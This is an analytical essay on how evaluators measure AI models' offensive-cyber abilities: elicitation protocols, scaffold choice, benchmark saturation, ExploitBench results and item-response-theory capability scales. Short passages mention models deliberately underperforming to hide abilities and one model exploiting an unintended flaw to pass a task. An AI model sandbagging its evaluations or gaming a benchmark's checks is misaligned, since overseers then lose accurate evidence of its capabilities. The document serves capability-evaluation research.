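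Part of the difference comes from the toolkit. A step-by-step comparison from Anthropic shows that the toolkit supplied the information about vulnerabilities and carried out the exploitation automatically. The researchers had also built some of its tools for these particular networks. *Incalmo* (2025), the full paper, reports success in 37 of 40 simulated networks and finds that the toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. Even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the networks, which suggests that much of the ability lies in the toolkit.

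The result is still good evidence of what an attacker with such a toolkit could do. It also gave an early indication of what later models would do without one. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) highlights Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete attacks on a minority of the networks with standard tools alone. The older Sonnet 3.5 had stopped before finding a target. UK AISI suggests that elicitation experiments might help forecast what future models can do in this way, though one example is little evidence of how reliable such forecasts would be.

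Further training can also add ability. Anthropic reports that targeted work on defensive cyber skills enabled Sonnet 4.5 to match or exceed Opus 4.1. Anyone with the right data and expertise could train an open-weight model for attack, and a test of the released version would not measure the added ability.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

AISI wrote its protocol because elicitation methods were inconsistent and results from one model or task often didn't carry over to another. The protocol is a checklist for planning, running and reporting an experiment.

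Researchers first choose a baseline, because the measured gain depends on it. In the Naptime results, GPT-4 Turbo gained 4 points on a single attempt over a baseline that included the crash detector, but it would have appeared to gain 20 points over one without it. Researchers also choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. Choosing the analysis early makes it harder to pick whichever comparison looks best afterwards.

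The next part relies more on judgment. Researchers look for obvious failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques until they run out of ones that might help. The protocol treats the more creative parts of this work as norms that will change with experience. At the end, researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, so colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

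Throughout, the protocol requires researchers to avoid data leakage, which happens when information from the test tasks influences the agent's design. METR's guidelines set out a procedure for preventing it:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set. In a related example protocol, METR (2024) suggests starting with its public tasks for development.
2. Run the agent on the development set, sort its failures and improve the agent. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and the evaluators have dealt with either every major type of failure or the five most important.
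3. Run the improved agent on the test set. Correct spurious failures there too, but leave real ones as failures. Evaluators may also correct a tradeoff if they decided to do so during development.
4. Compare the two scores. A much higher score on the development set suggests that the agent has become too closely fitted to it.

Suppose an agent solves 30% of both the development set and the test set before tuning. After tuning, it solves 60% of the development set and 42% of the test set, so only 12 points of the 30-point gain carried over to the test set. An evaluator who tuned and tested on the same tasks would have reported 60%, overestimating the agent's success rate on new tasks of the same kind by 18 points.

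A developer that wants to avoid stricter safeguards may prefer a low score, so if a score falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs, METR treats the drop as a sign of manipulation. METR also lets evaluators count a spurious failure, such as a refusal, as a success. This could make scores too high, because a model that refused a task might have failed it anyway. Rerunning the task without the refusal gives better evidence.

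The procedure takes a lot of work. METR asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short and explain why. AISI's case study in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 runs of nine models, and many of the runs were longer than 10,000 words. The procedure also needs enough similar tasks to divide, a requirement that is difficult to meet with cyber ranges. An evaluator who improves a scaffold on "The Last Ones" needs another comparable range to test it on.

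### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

An evaluator comparing several models can give them all the same simple scaffold or tune a separate one for each. A shared scaffold makes the comparison fair but leaves every model scoring below its ceiling. Tuning brings the scores closer to the ceilings, but the ranking then depends partly on how hard the evaluator worked on each model.

The best argument for a shared scaffold is that nobody can measure tuning effort well enough to equalise it. Suppose two models could both reach 70%, but a laboratory spends six weeks on its own model and two days on a rival's. It might report 70% and 50%, and the 20-point gap would come entirely from the difference in tuning. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for general AI agents, rejects product scaffolds for a similar reason. Their scores reflect the product's engineering as well as the model, and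 nobody can reproduce them once the product changes. It runs every model in the same scaffold instead. If METR's result for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 holds for other models, a shared scaffold also lowers scores only slightly.

Testing every model the same way can still favour some of them, as the original prompt in CyberSecEval 2 did. Checking whether the scaffold suits each model is one safeguard. Claw-Eval, for example, counted how often the scaffold rejected a model's tool calls because of their format. A high rate for one model would suggest that formatting was lowering its score. The overall rate was 3.3%, and three models from other companies had lower rates than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the format did not seem to favour Claude.

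The argument for tuning is that attackers will use whatever works. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ExploitBench, which gives every model the same scaffold and 300 turns, with an optional version that coaches the model on using them. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model achieved it on any flaw with the shared scaffold. With a proprietary scaffold, one other model achieved it on two. Mythos Preview still ranks first by a wide margin, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the shared-scaffold results that the other model could not achieve arbitrary code execution.

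ExploitGym gives every model the same prompts but runs each one with the scaffold its developer recommends. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic ran Mythos Preview with Anthropic's Claude Code. Using the recommended scaffolds is closer to how people use the models, but the ranking then also reflects any difference in quality between the companies' products.

Evaluators can't correct for the effect of the scaffold by subtracting a fixed number of points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of how agents reproduce published research, found that scaffolds also change how a model solves a task. Opus 4.6 took its answer from a picture of a figure in 3% of runs with Claude Code and 31% with another scaffold. A scaffold that suits how one model works may therefore hinder another.

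The two approaches support different claims, so an evaluator with enough money should use both. A shared scaffold is the better starting point for a relative claim, and the claim is much safer if the order stays the same when each model uses its best available scaffold. For an absolute claim, the evaluator should report the best result from any set-up, along with the time and money spent on tuning. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that comparable conditions don't guarantee full elicitation. Publishing the score after each round of tuning would also help. Palisade's score kept rising for weeks, and if a score is still rising when tuning stops, the ceiling is probably higher.

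There is no settled international rule on elicitation effort. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, leaves scaffold design to more specialised guides.

### Whose ceiling?

How much tuning an evaluator should do depends on the type of attacker being considered. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A novice can't write a specialised scaffold but can use someone else's.

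Two experiments at the research organisation RAND show how much elicitation effort can matter. In the first, people had eight hours to attempt a set of CTF challenges with the help of chatbots based on leading models from August 2025. Some had a background in security. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports the second experiment, in which Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6, attempted the same challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

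In the first experiment, AI gave little help with hacking to novices who typed questions into a chatbot, but a novice with an agent may not need to understand the answers. RAND changed both the model and how novices used it, so the results don't show which change mattered more. Running the August 2025 models in Claude Code would help separate the two effects.

The second experiment doesn't directly measure what novices can do, either. Researchers wrote the simple prompts and dealt with hung processes, while a real novice might have failed to install the software or given up when a process hung. In at least one case, a model also used progress that another model had left on the target. To measure what each model can do alone, evaluators have to reset the target between runs.

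Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a test team can put an upper limit on what human attackers could achieve if the team is more capable than the attackers. For example, a hundred full-time contractors could plausibly stand in for lone attackers. The argument also assumes that the model cooperates, but a model might deliberately perform below its ability. *The Elicitation Game* tests how well elicitation methods work on models trained to hide abilities behind a password.

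No test team can match the combined efforts of everyone who works on AI. Redwood Research therefore suggests repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, so that a developer can respond if a model becomes more dangerous. That works while the model stays on the developer's servers. After releasing the weights, the developer can still repeat the tests but can't withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

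## When a benchmark is too easy to separate the strongest models

Larger budgets and better scaffolds bring a score closer to the model's ceiling. They also push strong models' scores towards the top of the benchmark, where they have little room to differ. A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the highest attainable score that the benchmark no longer separates strong models.

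Scores bunch together well before any model reaches 100%. Suppose model B's odds of solving any task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are four times model A's. On 40 hard tasks, A solves 20% and B solves 50%, a lead of 12 tasks. On 40 easy tasks, A solves 95% and B solves 98.7%, a lead of about 1.5 tasks. B has the same advantage in odds on both sets, but a couple of refusals or crashed runs could erase its lead on the easy tasks.

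### When nobody can score 100%

Some tasks have misleading descriptions, faulty grading or no solution, so the highest attainable score may be well below 100%. A benchmark can then be functionally saturated at a score that looks unremarkable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses the term for benchmarks whose construction makes higher scores impossible or a matter of chance, even for a model that performs perfectly.

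Epoch AI estimated the highest achievable score for two benchmarks. In CyberGym, about 5% of the flaws are described too vaguely, so Epoch treats 95% as the maximum. It suspects that even this is too high, because the prompt doesn't make clear that the agent must trigger the flaw described. An agent that crashes the program through a different flaw fails the task, though it might have passed with clearer instructions.

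For ExploitGym the adjustment is much larger. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws would let an attacker run code in the default setting, so it takes 65% as the maximum and computes

adjusted score = raw score / 0.65

Mythos Preview's 157 successes out of 898 are 17.5% of all tasks, but about 27% of the tasks that seem solvable. At scores that low, the exact maximum hardly matters, and Epoch AI's conclusions held for any maximum of 50% or more. The maximum matters more now that scores are higher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (November 2026) reported a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. That is 69% of the attainable score if the maximum is 70%, and 81% if it is 60%. If the maximum is 50%, the benchmark is already saturated.

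Experts can also set the maximum too low. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) mentions flaws with which Mythos Preview got much further than experienced exploit researchers had thought possible. When a model scores near an estimated maximum, it may have nearly exhausted the benchmark, or the estimate may be too low.

Grading errors, like impossible tasks, limit the scores that models can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this problem in SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines. The public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw a submission had used, so OpenAI added an AI agent that checks the cause of each crash.

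### How Cybench filled up

Cybench's developers took its challenges from four hacking competitions and chose them to cover a wide range of difficulty. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the top score at 10% in early 2024. Most models scored below 25% at the end of that year. Scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025 and reached 82% in November. By April 2026, no higher score was possible. Rathod (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview solved every challenge with a pass@1 of 100%.

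These scores are hard to compare over time. Some are developers' own results on only part of the benchmark, and the record's maintainers lowered some older scores because of contamination (test material in a model's training data). Still, private tests suggest that much of the rise was real. On the hardest of Irregular's unpublished single-skill tasks, the success rate of leading models rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes part of that gain to better scaffolds and tools.

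OpenAI's internal CTF tasks were useful for an even shorter time. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the tasks as saturated, along with CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications.

### What a saturated test is still good for

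In the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "useless". Armadin's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. He was nearly right about ranking the strongest systems, but saturated tests have other uses.

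A benchmark that is too easy to separate the strongest models can still confirm that a model has reached a given level. A model that solves nearly all of Cybench can solve professional competition puzzles, and harder tests don't change that. OpenAI used its CTF tasks and CVE-Bench to check whether a model had reached "High" cyber capability on its own risk scale. Once models passed both tests easily, the answer was clear, and the company needed harder tests for the next level, "Critical".

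A saturated benchmark can still compare weaker models. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash's 12-point lead over Opus 4.8 was large enough to be informative at that budget. GPT-5.5 missed the last six points only because it refused some tasks, so a model that scored 100% would not have shown greater skill.

When a benchmark is too easy, evaluators can't use it to rank the strongest models, track how fast they improve or suggest where their limits are. Anthropic faced this problem when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model at the time. The company instead had it search real software for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. Such demonstrations are good evidence of a model's minimum capability, but they don't give outsiders a score for comparing it with another company's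 model.

### Did GPT-5.5 match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. At the end of April, AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reported that the two models performed similarly. Willison (2026) also called them comparable and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. If the models were comparable, restricting Mythos Preview had done little to keep attackers from getting similar capabilities.

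On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. That 2.8-point gap is too small to rank the two models. Earlier in April, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview, which differs from its later figure for the same model by 4.4 points.

In May, two harder benchmarks showed a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which people had thought were equal. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none under the same conditions. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had seemed equal: some tests had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and many of the benchmarks were close to saturated. The results below help to distinguish between these explanations.

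| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", earlier version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| "The Last Ones", newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cybench | 100% | 94.0%, all failures refusals |
| ExploitBench, code execution | 18 of 41 flaws | 0 of 41 flaws |

The earlier version probably explains AISI's result. Saturation is a poor explanation because both models scored near 70% on the expert tasks, which seemed to leave room for a stronger model to score higher. Epoch AI also judges that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5. The newer version AISI received finished "The Last Ones" twice as often, and it finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had completed before. The counts on "The Last Ones" are small, and if two models had the same chance of finishing, a split at least as uneven as six to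 three would occur about 37% of the time.

Saturation explains the similar Cybench scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 better than the choice of Mythos Preview version does. A model can't score above 100%, so even the best version of Mythos Preview would have scored about the same as GPT-5.5.

The size of the real gap depends on the test. Mythos Preview's lead was much smaller on ExploitGym, at 157 tasks to 120. ExploitGym covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench, and the two differ in their defences and scaffolds. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time for the two models, so it is unclear which condition widened the gap. Those who called the models comparable were right about the version AISI had tested, but the version Anthropic's partners were using was stronger, at least at building exploits.

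### ExploitBench's ladder

Many exploit tests record only whether an attack succeeded. Lee and Brumley wanted to know how far an agent gets before it fails. For each of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the agent receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no working attack. The engine's usual defences are on, including a sandbox that confines the effects of a flaw to one part of the program's memory.

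The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Each model gets three runs of 300 turns at every flaw, and a capability counts if the model demonstrates it in any run. The table gives the number of flaws on which five of the nine models reached each tier.

| Tier | Capabilities in tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
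| Reaches the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gains control inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gains access to memory outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes control of the program | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 reached the last tier on only one flaw, where it redirected the program but did not get it to run code that GPT-5.5 had supplied. Each of the eight publicly available models stopped at or before the sandbox on most flaws, while Mythos Preview got past it on about half.

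A program grades every submission. It sets random challenges, changes them over three rounds and gives credit only if the exploit passes every round. This blocks a common shortcut, in which an agent copies a memory address that worked once. An audit found 429 submissions with such fixed addresses, and none had earned credit. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the records to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. They published the records for the public models but not for Mythos Preview.

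### How partial credit adds resolution

The table's five tiers are in effect five tests of different difficulty built from the same 41 flaws. The easiest tier is saturated, since all nine models reached the flawed code on at least 38. On the hardest, code execution, eight models tie at zero, so that tier alone would separate only 8 of the 36 possible pairs. No two models triggered the same number of flaws. Some of those differences are only one or two flaws, but the middle tiers clearly separate GPT-5.5 from Haiku 4.5, which would have tied if only code execution counted.

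The models' order depends on the tier, though. Among the public models, GPT-5.5 triggered the most flaws, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on the most flaws. Combining the tiers into a single score requires weighting them. ExploitBench does this by counting capabilities, so the tier with five capabilities counts for more than the tier with two.

Partial credit also makes a score easy to misread as an absolute claim. A model that gained full control inside the sandbox on every flaw but never escaped it would have 9 of 16 capabilities, or 56%, without one complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July with no code execution. The Decoder reports that on the public leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 capabilities and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. GPT-5.5 therefore had more than half of Mythos Preview's points, but it had reached code execution on only two flaws, compared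 with 21 for Mythos Preview. Reporting counts for each tier avoids this confusion, because each count is itself a floor claim.

### Does coaching remove the barrier?

If the public models failed at the sandbox because they used their turns badly, some guidance might help them succeed. Lee and Brumley tested this with automatic prompts. An agent received a prompt to submit its work if it went 50 turns without submitting, a warning when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and a prompt to continue if it stopped early.

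The effect of coaching varied by model. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview's code executions fell from 18 to 16. No public model achieved code execution with coaching, and GPT-5.5 achieved code execution only with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

Lee and Brumley conclude that coaching and better handling of long records can save time and money, but that their absence does not hold the public models back. Their cost figures support the saving only for Codex, which cut GPT-5.5's average cost per run from $51 to $10. Coached runs cost more than uncoached ones for eight of the nine models.

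They also argue that the models were limited by their reasoning, not by the number of turns. Failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most would have ended at the limit if they had been short of turns. This is reasonable evidence that a few more turns would not have helped. They add that Mythos Preview succeeded within the same 300 turns, but that shows only that 300 turns are enough for a stronger model. A weaker model might still succeed with many more turns or a different scaffold.

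The turn limit did hold back a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a newer set of V8 flaws, it scored 5.5% with the 300-turn limit and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits, according to a note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

On September 1, 2026, less than four months after Lee and Brumley's paper, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 70%. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

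The scoring rule is generous. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded all 16 capabilities if any attempt achieved code execution. A model that succeeded in only 60% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in five with probability

1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 99%

and would have about a two-thirds chance of doing so on all 41 flaws. A perfect score is therefore compatible with frequent failures, although a perfect score at low effort suggests that Astra failed less often than that. OpenAI had also changed its metric and test infrastructure since its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which slightly raised scores overall. The 100% can't be set beside the leaderboard averages from May, which describe typical attempts.

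Contamination is a more serious concern. The 41 flaws are public, and people have written about how to exploit them. ExploitBench's random challenges stop an agent from pasting in a fixed answer, but the agent can still use a method it remembers. OpenAI warns that the result may be inflated and gives an example in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw in one task, recalled a different known flaw in the same version of the engine, and used that to achieve code execution.

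ExploitBench gave credit for this because its final check confirms that the agent's code ran, but not which flaw let it in. The effect could be large. When Cheng and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, which does check which flaw was used, the model captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157. Astra's score is therefore good evidence that it can break into these versions of the engine, but weaker evidence that it can turn any given flaw into an exploit, the ability the benchmark was designed to measure.

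To reduce contamination, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%. The drop from 100% doesn't measure contamination, because the new test counts only code execution, covers newer versions of Chrome and may include flaws that no one could exploit under its conditions. The new test is much more useful for comparing models, since Astra's score is more than three times GPT-5.6 Sol's, even using Sol's more favourable score of 11.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

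### Harder tasks, partial credit or tighter budgets

Harder tasks are the best way to restore a ranking, since they separate strong models and can also raise the minimum capability that the results demonstrate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were both strong on Irregular's single-skill tasks, so the differences were small. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench consists almost entirely of previously unknown flaws, which also limits contamination. Astra solved 10 of its 22 challenges and Sol solved one.

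Evaluators may not know whether a very hard task has a solution, so a low score can be difficult to interpret. New tests also take a lot of work to build and may not stay hard for long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Partial credit helps separate models when tasks are too hard, but not when they have become too easy. It separated the public models on ExploitBench in May, but by September Astra had reached the top of the ladder on every task. Evaluators could add higher rungs. A natural next one would test whether an exploit still works when the attacker doesn't know the target's exact version, which Lee and Brumley did not grade. Requiring success on all five attempts instead of one would also bring failures back, and it would support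 a claim about reliability that the present score can't.

Tightening the budget is the easiest remedy because evaluators can keep the same tasks. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens is one example. Limiting the number of attempts can also help. On SRE-Bench, a test of understanding programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts but 88.0% in one, so a one-attempt limit leaves some room for a stronger successor to score higher. Tightening doesn't always produce failures, since Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort. When it does, the lower scores are a weaker measure of what each model can do. An evaluator who needs a tight budget to continue an old series should also publish the score at a generous budget, even if that score is 100%.

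## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

When evaluators replace a saturated benchmark, they often lose the comparison with older models because nobody runs those models on the new test. A statistical method called item response theory can restore the comparison. Psychologists developed it for exams, to put students and questions on the same scale. CAISI and Epoch AI now use it to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. That score is easy to mistake for an absolute measure of hacking ability.

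### How item response theory works

The simplest version gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task.

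The evaluator can't observe θ or δ directly, so a program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of successes and failures. It has to estimate both together, because a task counts as hard if only able models solve it, and identifying the able models requires knowing which tasks are hard.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A took only test X and scored 50%, model C took only test Y and scored 50%, and model B took both, scoring 80% on X and 20% on Y. For simplicity, all the tasks within each test are equally hard. On X, B's odds of solving a task are 4 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1, so B's odds are four times A's. On Y, C's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 4, so C's odds are four times B's. C's odds are therefore 16 times A's, which means C should solve about 94% of test X.

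This comparison depends entirely on B. If an unsuitable scaffold had lowered B's score on Y from 20% to 10%, C's odds would have appeared to be 36 times A's, with no change in A or C. The link between two tests is more reliable when many models have taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 general benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

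### CAISI's scale

CAISI uses the simplest version and reports the results in points, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. With ability A and difficulty D in points, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 9, so it solves the task 10/19 of the time, or about 53%.

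| First model's chance on a task | Model 200 points stronger | Model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The same 400-point advantage raises the success rate by 43 percentage points on one task and 9 on another. Its effect on a benchmark's average score also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark because it solves every task half the time. A model 400 points stronger would score 91%. But if the first model solves half the tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the stronger model would score only about 55%.

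CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking, using ExploitBench, 285 difficult CTF challenges called CTF-Archive-Diamond, and older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. It gives every model a ReAct scaffold and the same budget, with 300 messages per task on ExploitBench and a million "weighted tokens" on the CTF challenges. Output counts in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 300,000 new input tokens and 30 million total input tokens would therefore use 869,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's cap may be much looser than AISI's 2.5 million ordinary tokens.

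Item response theory can also save evaluators from running every challenge. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF challenges and used the fitted scale to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set. Because such an estimate is derived from the scale, it can't also count as evidence that the scale is right.

### Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI often has only a model's average score on a benchmark, so it treats the whole benchmark as a single item and adds a slope, α:

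score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty and shallow when they vary widely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks with the same D. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on the steeper benchmark and about 35 on the shallower one.

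In June 2026, Epoch AI applied this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called the result the Cyber-ECI, after its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A lead of 7 months means that Mythos Preview reached its score 7 months earlier than the trend line predicts. Its lead over its closest rival, GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, was worth roughly four months of progress. The intervals for the two models' leads over the trend line overlap, but an error in the line would shift both leads in the same direction. The order of the two models is therefore more certain than the overlap suggests.

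The Cyber-ECI mostly measures how well models build exploits. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that were false alarms. This result may reflect the state of curl's code more than the model's ability, since other AI tools had already searched it.

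The current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general pool. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method makes scores in every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The cyber scores can still show a sudden jump by one model, but they can't show whether hacking ability is improving faster than, say, mathematical ability.

### Is the scale absolute?

If an evaluator adds 1,000 points to every ability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted chances of success. The data therefore can't determine where zero is, so somebody has to choose it. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes both the zero and the size of a point. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the general index. That score puts it above GPT-5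 and level with Claude Fable 5.1, but doesn't identify any task the model can do. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute values on the index are meaningless by themselves. CAISI's zero is just as arbitrary, but its points have a clearer meaning, because a 400-point increase in ability always multiplies the odds of success by ten.

The scale can also hide the fact that a budget is too small for every model. Suppose an evaluator reran all the tests with a larger budget, and this tripled every model's odds of success on every task. The program could fit the new results by lowering every difficulty and leaving every ability unchanged. On a scale fixed by two reference models, like Epoch AI's, no model's score would change, even though every model was more capable than the first tests suggested. In practice, newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the gaps between models would change, but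 the scores still wouldn't reflect the shortfall common to all models.

Differences in protocol between benchmarks distort the ranking less than differences within a benchmark. Most of the source benchmarks for the June index allow one attempt per task, but one allows eight, one allows 12 and one allows 16. If a generous rule applies to every model on a benchmark, the program mostly treats the benchmark as easier, but if it applies to only some models, their extra successes count as ability. Epoch AI used runs of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" for every model except GPT-4o, which had 10 million. It accepted the exception because GPT-4o had stopped improving well before its limit.

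To tell what a model with a given score can do, evaluators need tasks with a known real-world meaning on the same scale. If a simulated network attack has a difficulty of 1,100 points and a model has an ability of 1,260, the model should succeed about 72% of the time. Evaluators can calculate that percentage from the scale, but they have to examine the simulation's design to judge what a success would mean for a real company.

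Zero Energy is a good candidate for such a task because AISI has described its limits in detail. For example, Help Net Security reports that one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was turned off and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. However, both Astra models always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the results show only that its difficulty lies between Sol's ability and the Astras'. When UK AISI and CAISI stated what kind of network Kimi K3 could attack, they relied on its success in a cyber range, not on its position on CAISI's scale.

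People can serve as reference points too. Ho and colleagues converted general capability scores into time horizons, which are measured in human working time. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* adds nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, to the general index as test-takers. A cyber version could show which models perform like a security professional on the tested tasks, but not how closely those tasks resemble real attacks.

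### One number for several skills

If a single ability determined success, a stronger model would have a better chance on every task. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, which seems to contradict this, though chance could explain some of it. Suppose an older model solves a task 50% of the time and a newer one is 100 points stronger on CAISI's scale, which gives it a 64% chance. With five runs each, the newer model will record fewer successes about 22% of the time. With a 400-point lead, that would happen about 2.5% of the time.

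A rate of 10–30% is therefore unsurprising for two similar models on tasks of medium difficulty, but hard to reconcile with a single ability if one model is far stronger. AISI's note doesn't give the number of runs or the gap in ability between the models. Repeating the tasks that show apparent reversals many more times would help identify the real ones, because those caused by chance should mostly disappear.

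The scores that CAISI published in July are harder to explain by chance.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench and trails it by 4.9 on the CTF challenges. The reversal is uncertain, since 4.9 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. But if one ability explained both results, Mythos Preview should have had a clear lead on the CTF challenges too. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are also nearly level on ExploitBench and 22 points apart on the CTF challenges. A single number per model will be too high for one of these skills or too low for the other. The same problem arises with GLM-5.2, which did better on AISI's narrow tasks than on AISI's cyber ranges.

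A model's position on a combined scale depends on which benchmarks are included and how much weight each one gets. Epoch AI's June index treated the four difficulty levels of AISI's CTF tasks as four benchmarks, which favours models that are good at CTF tasks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight, even though the results are the same. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the wider objection that the fitted values depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks are included.

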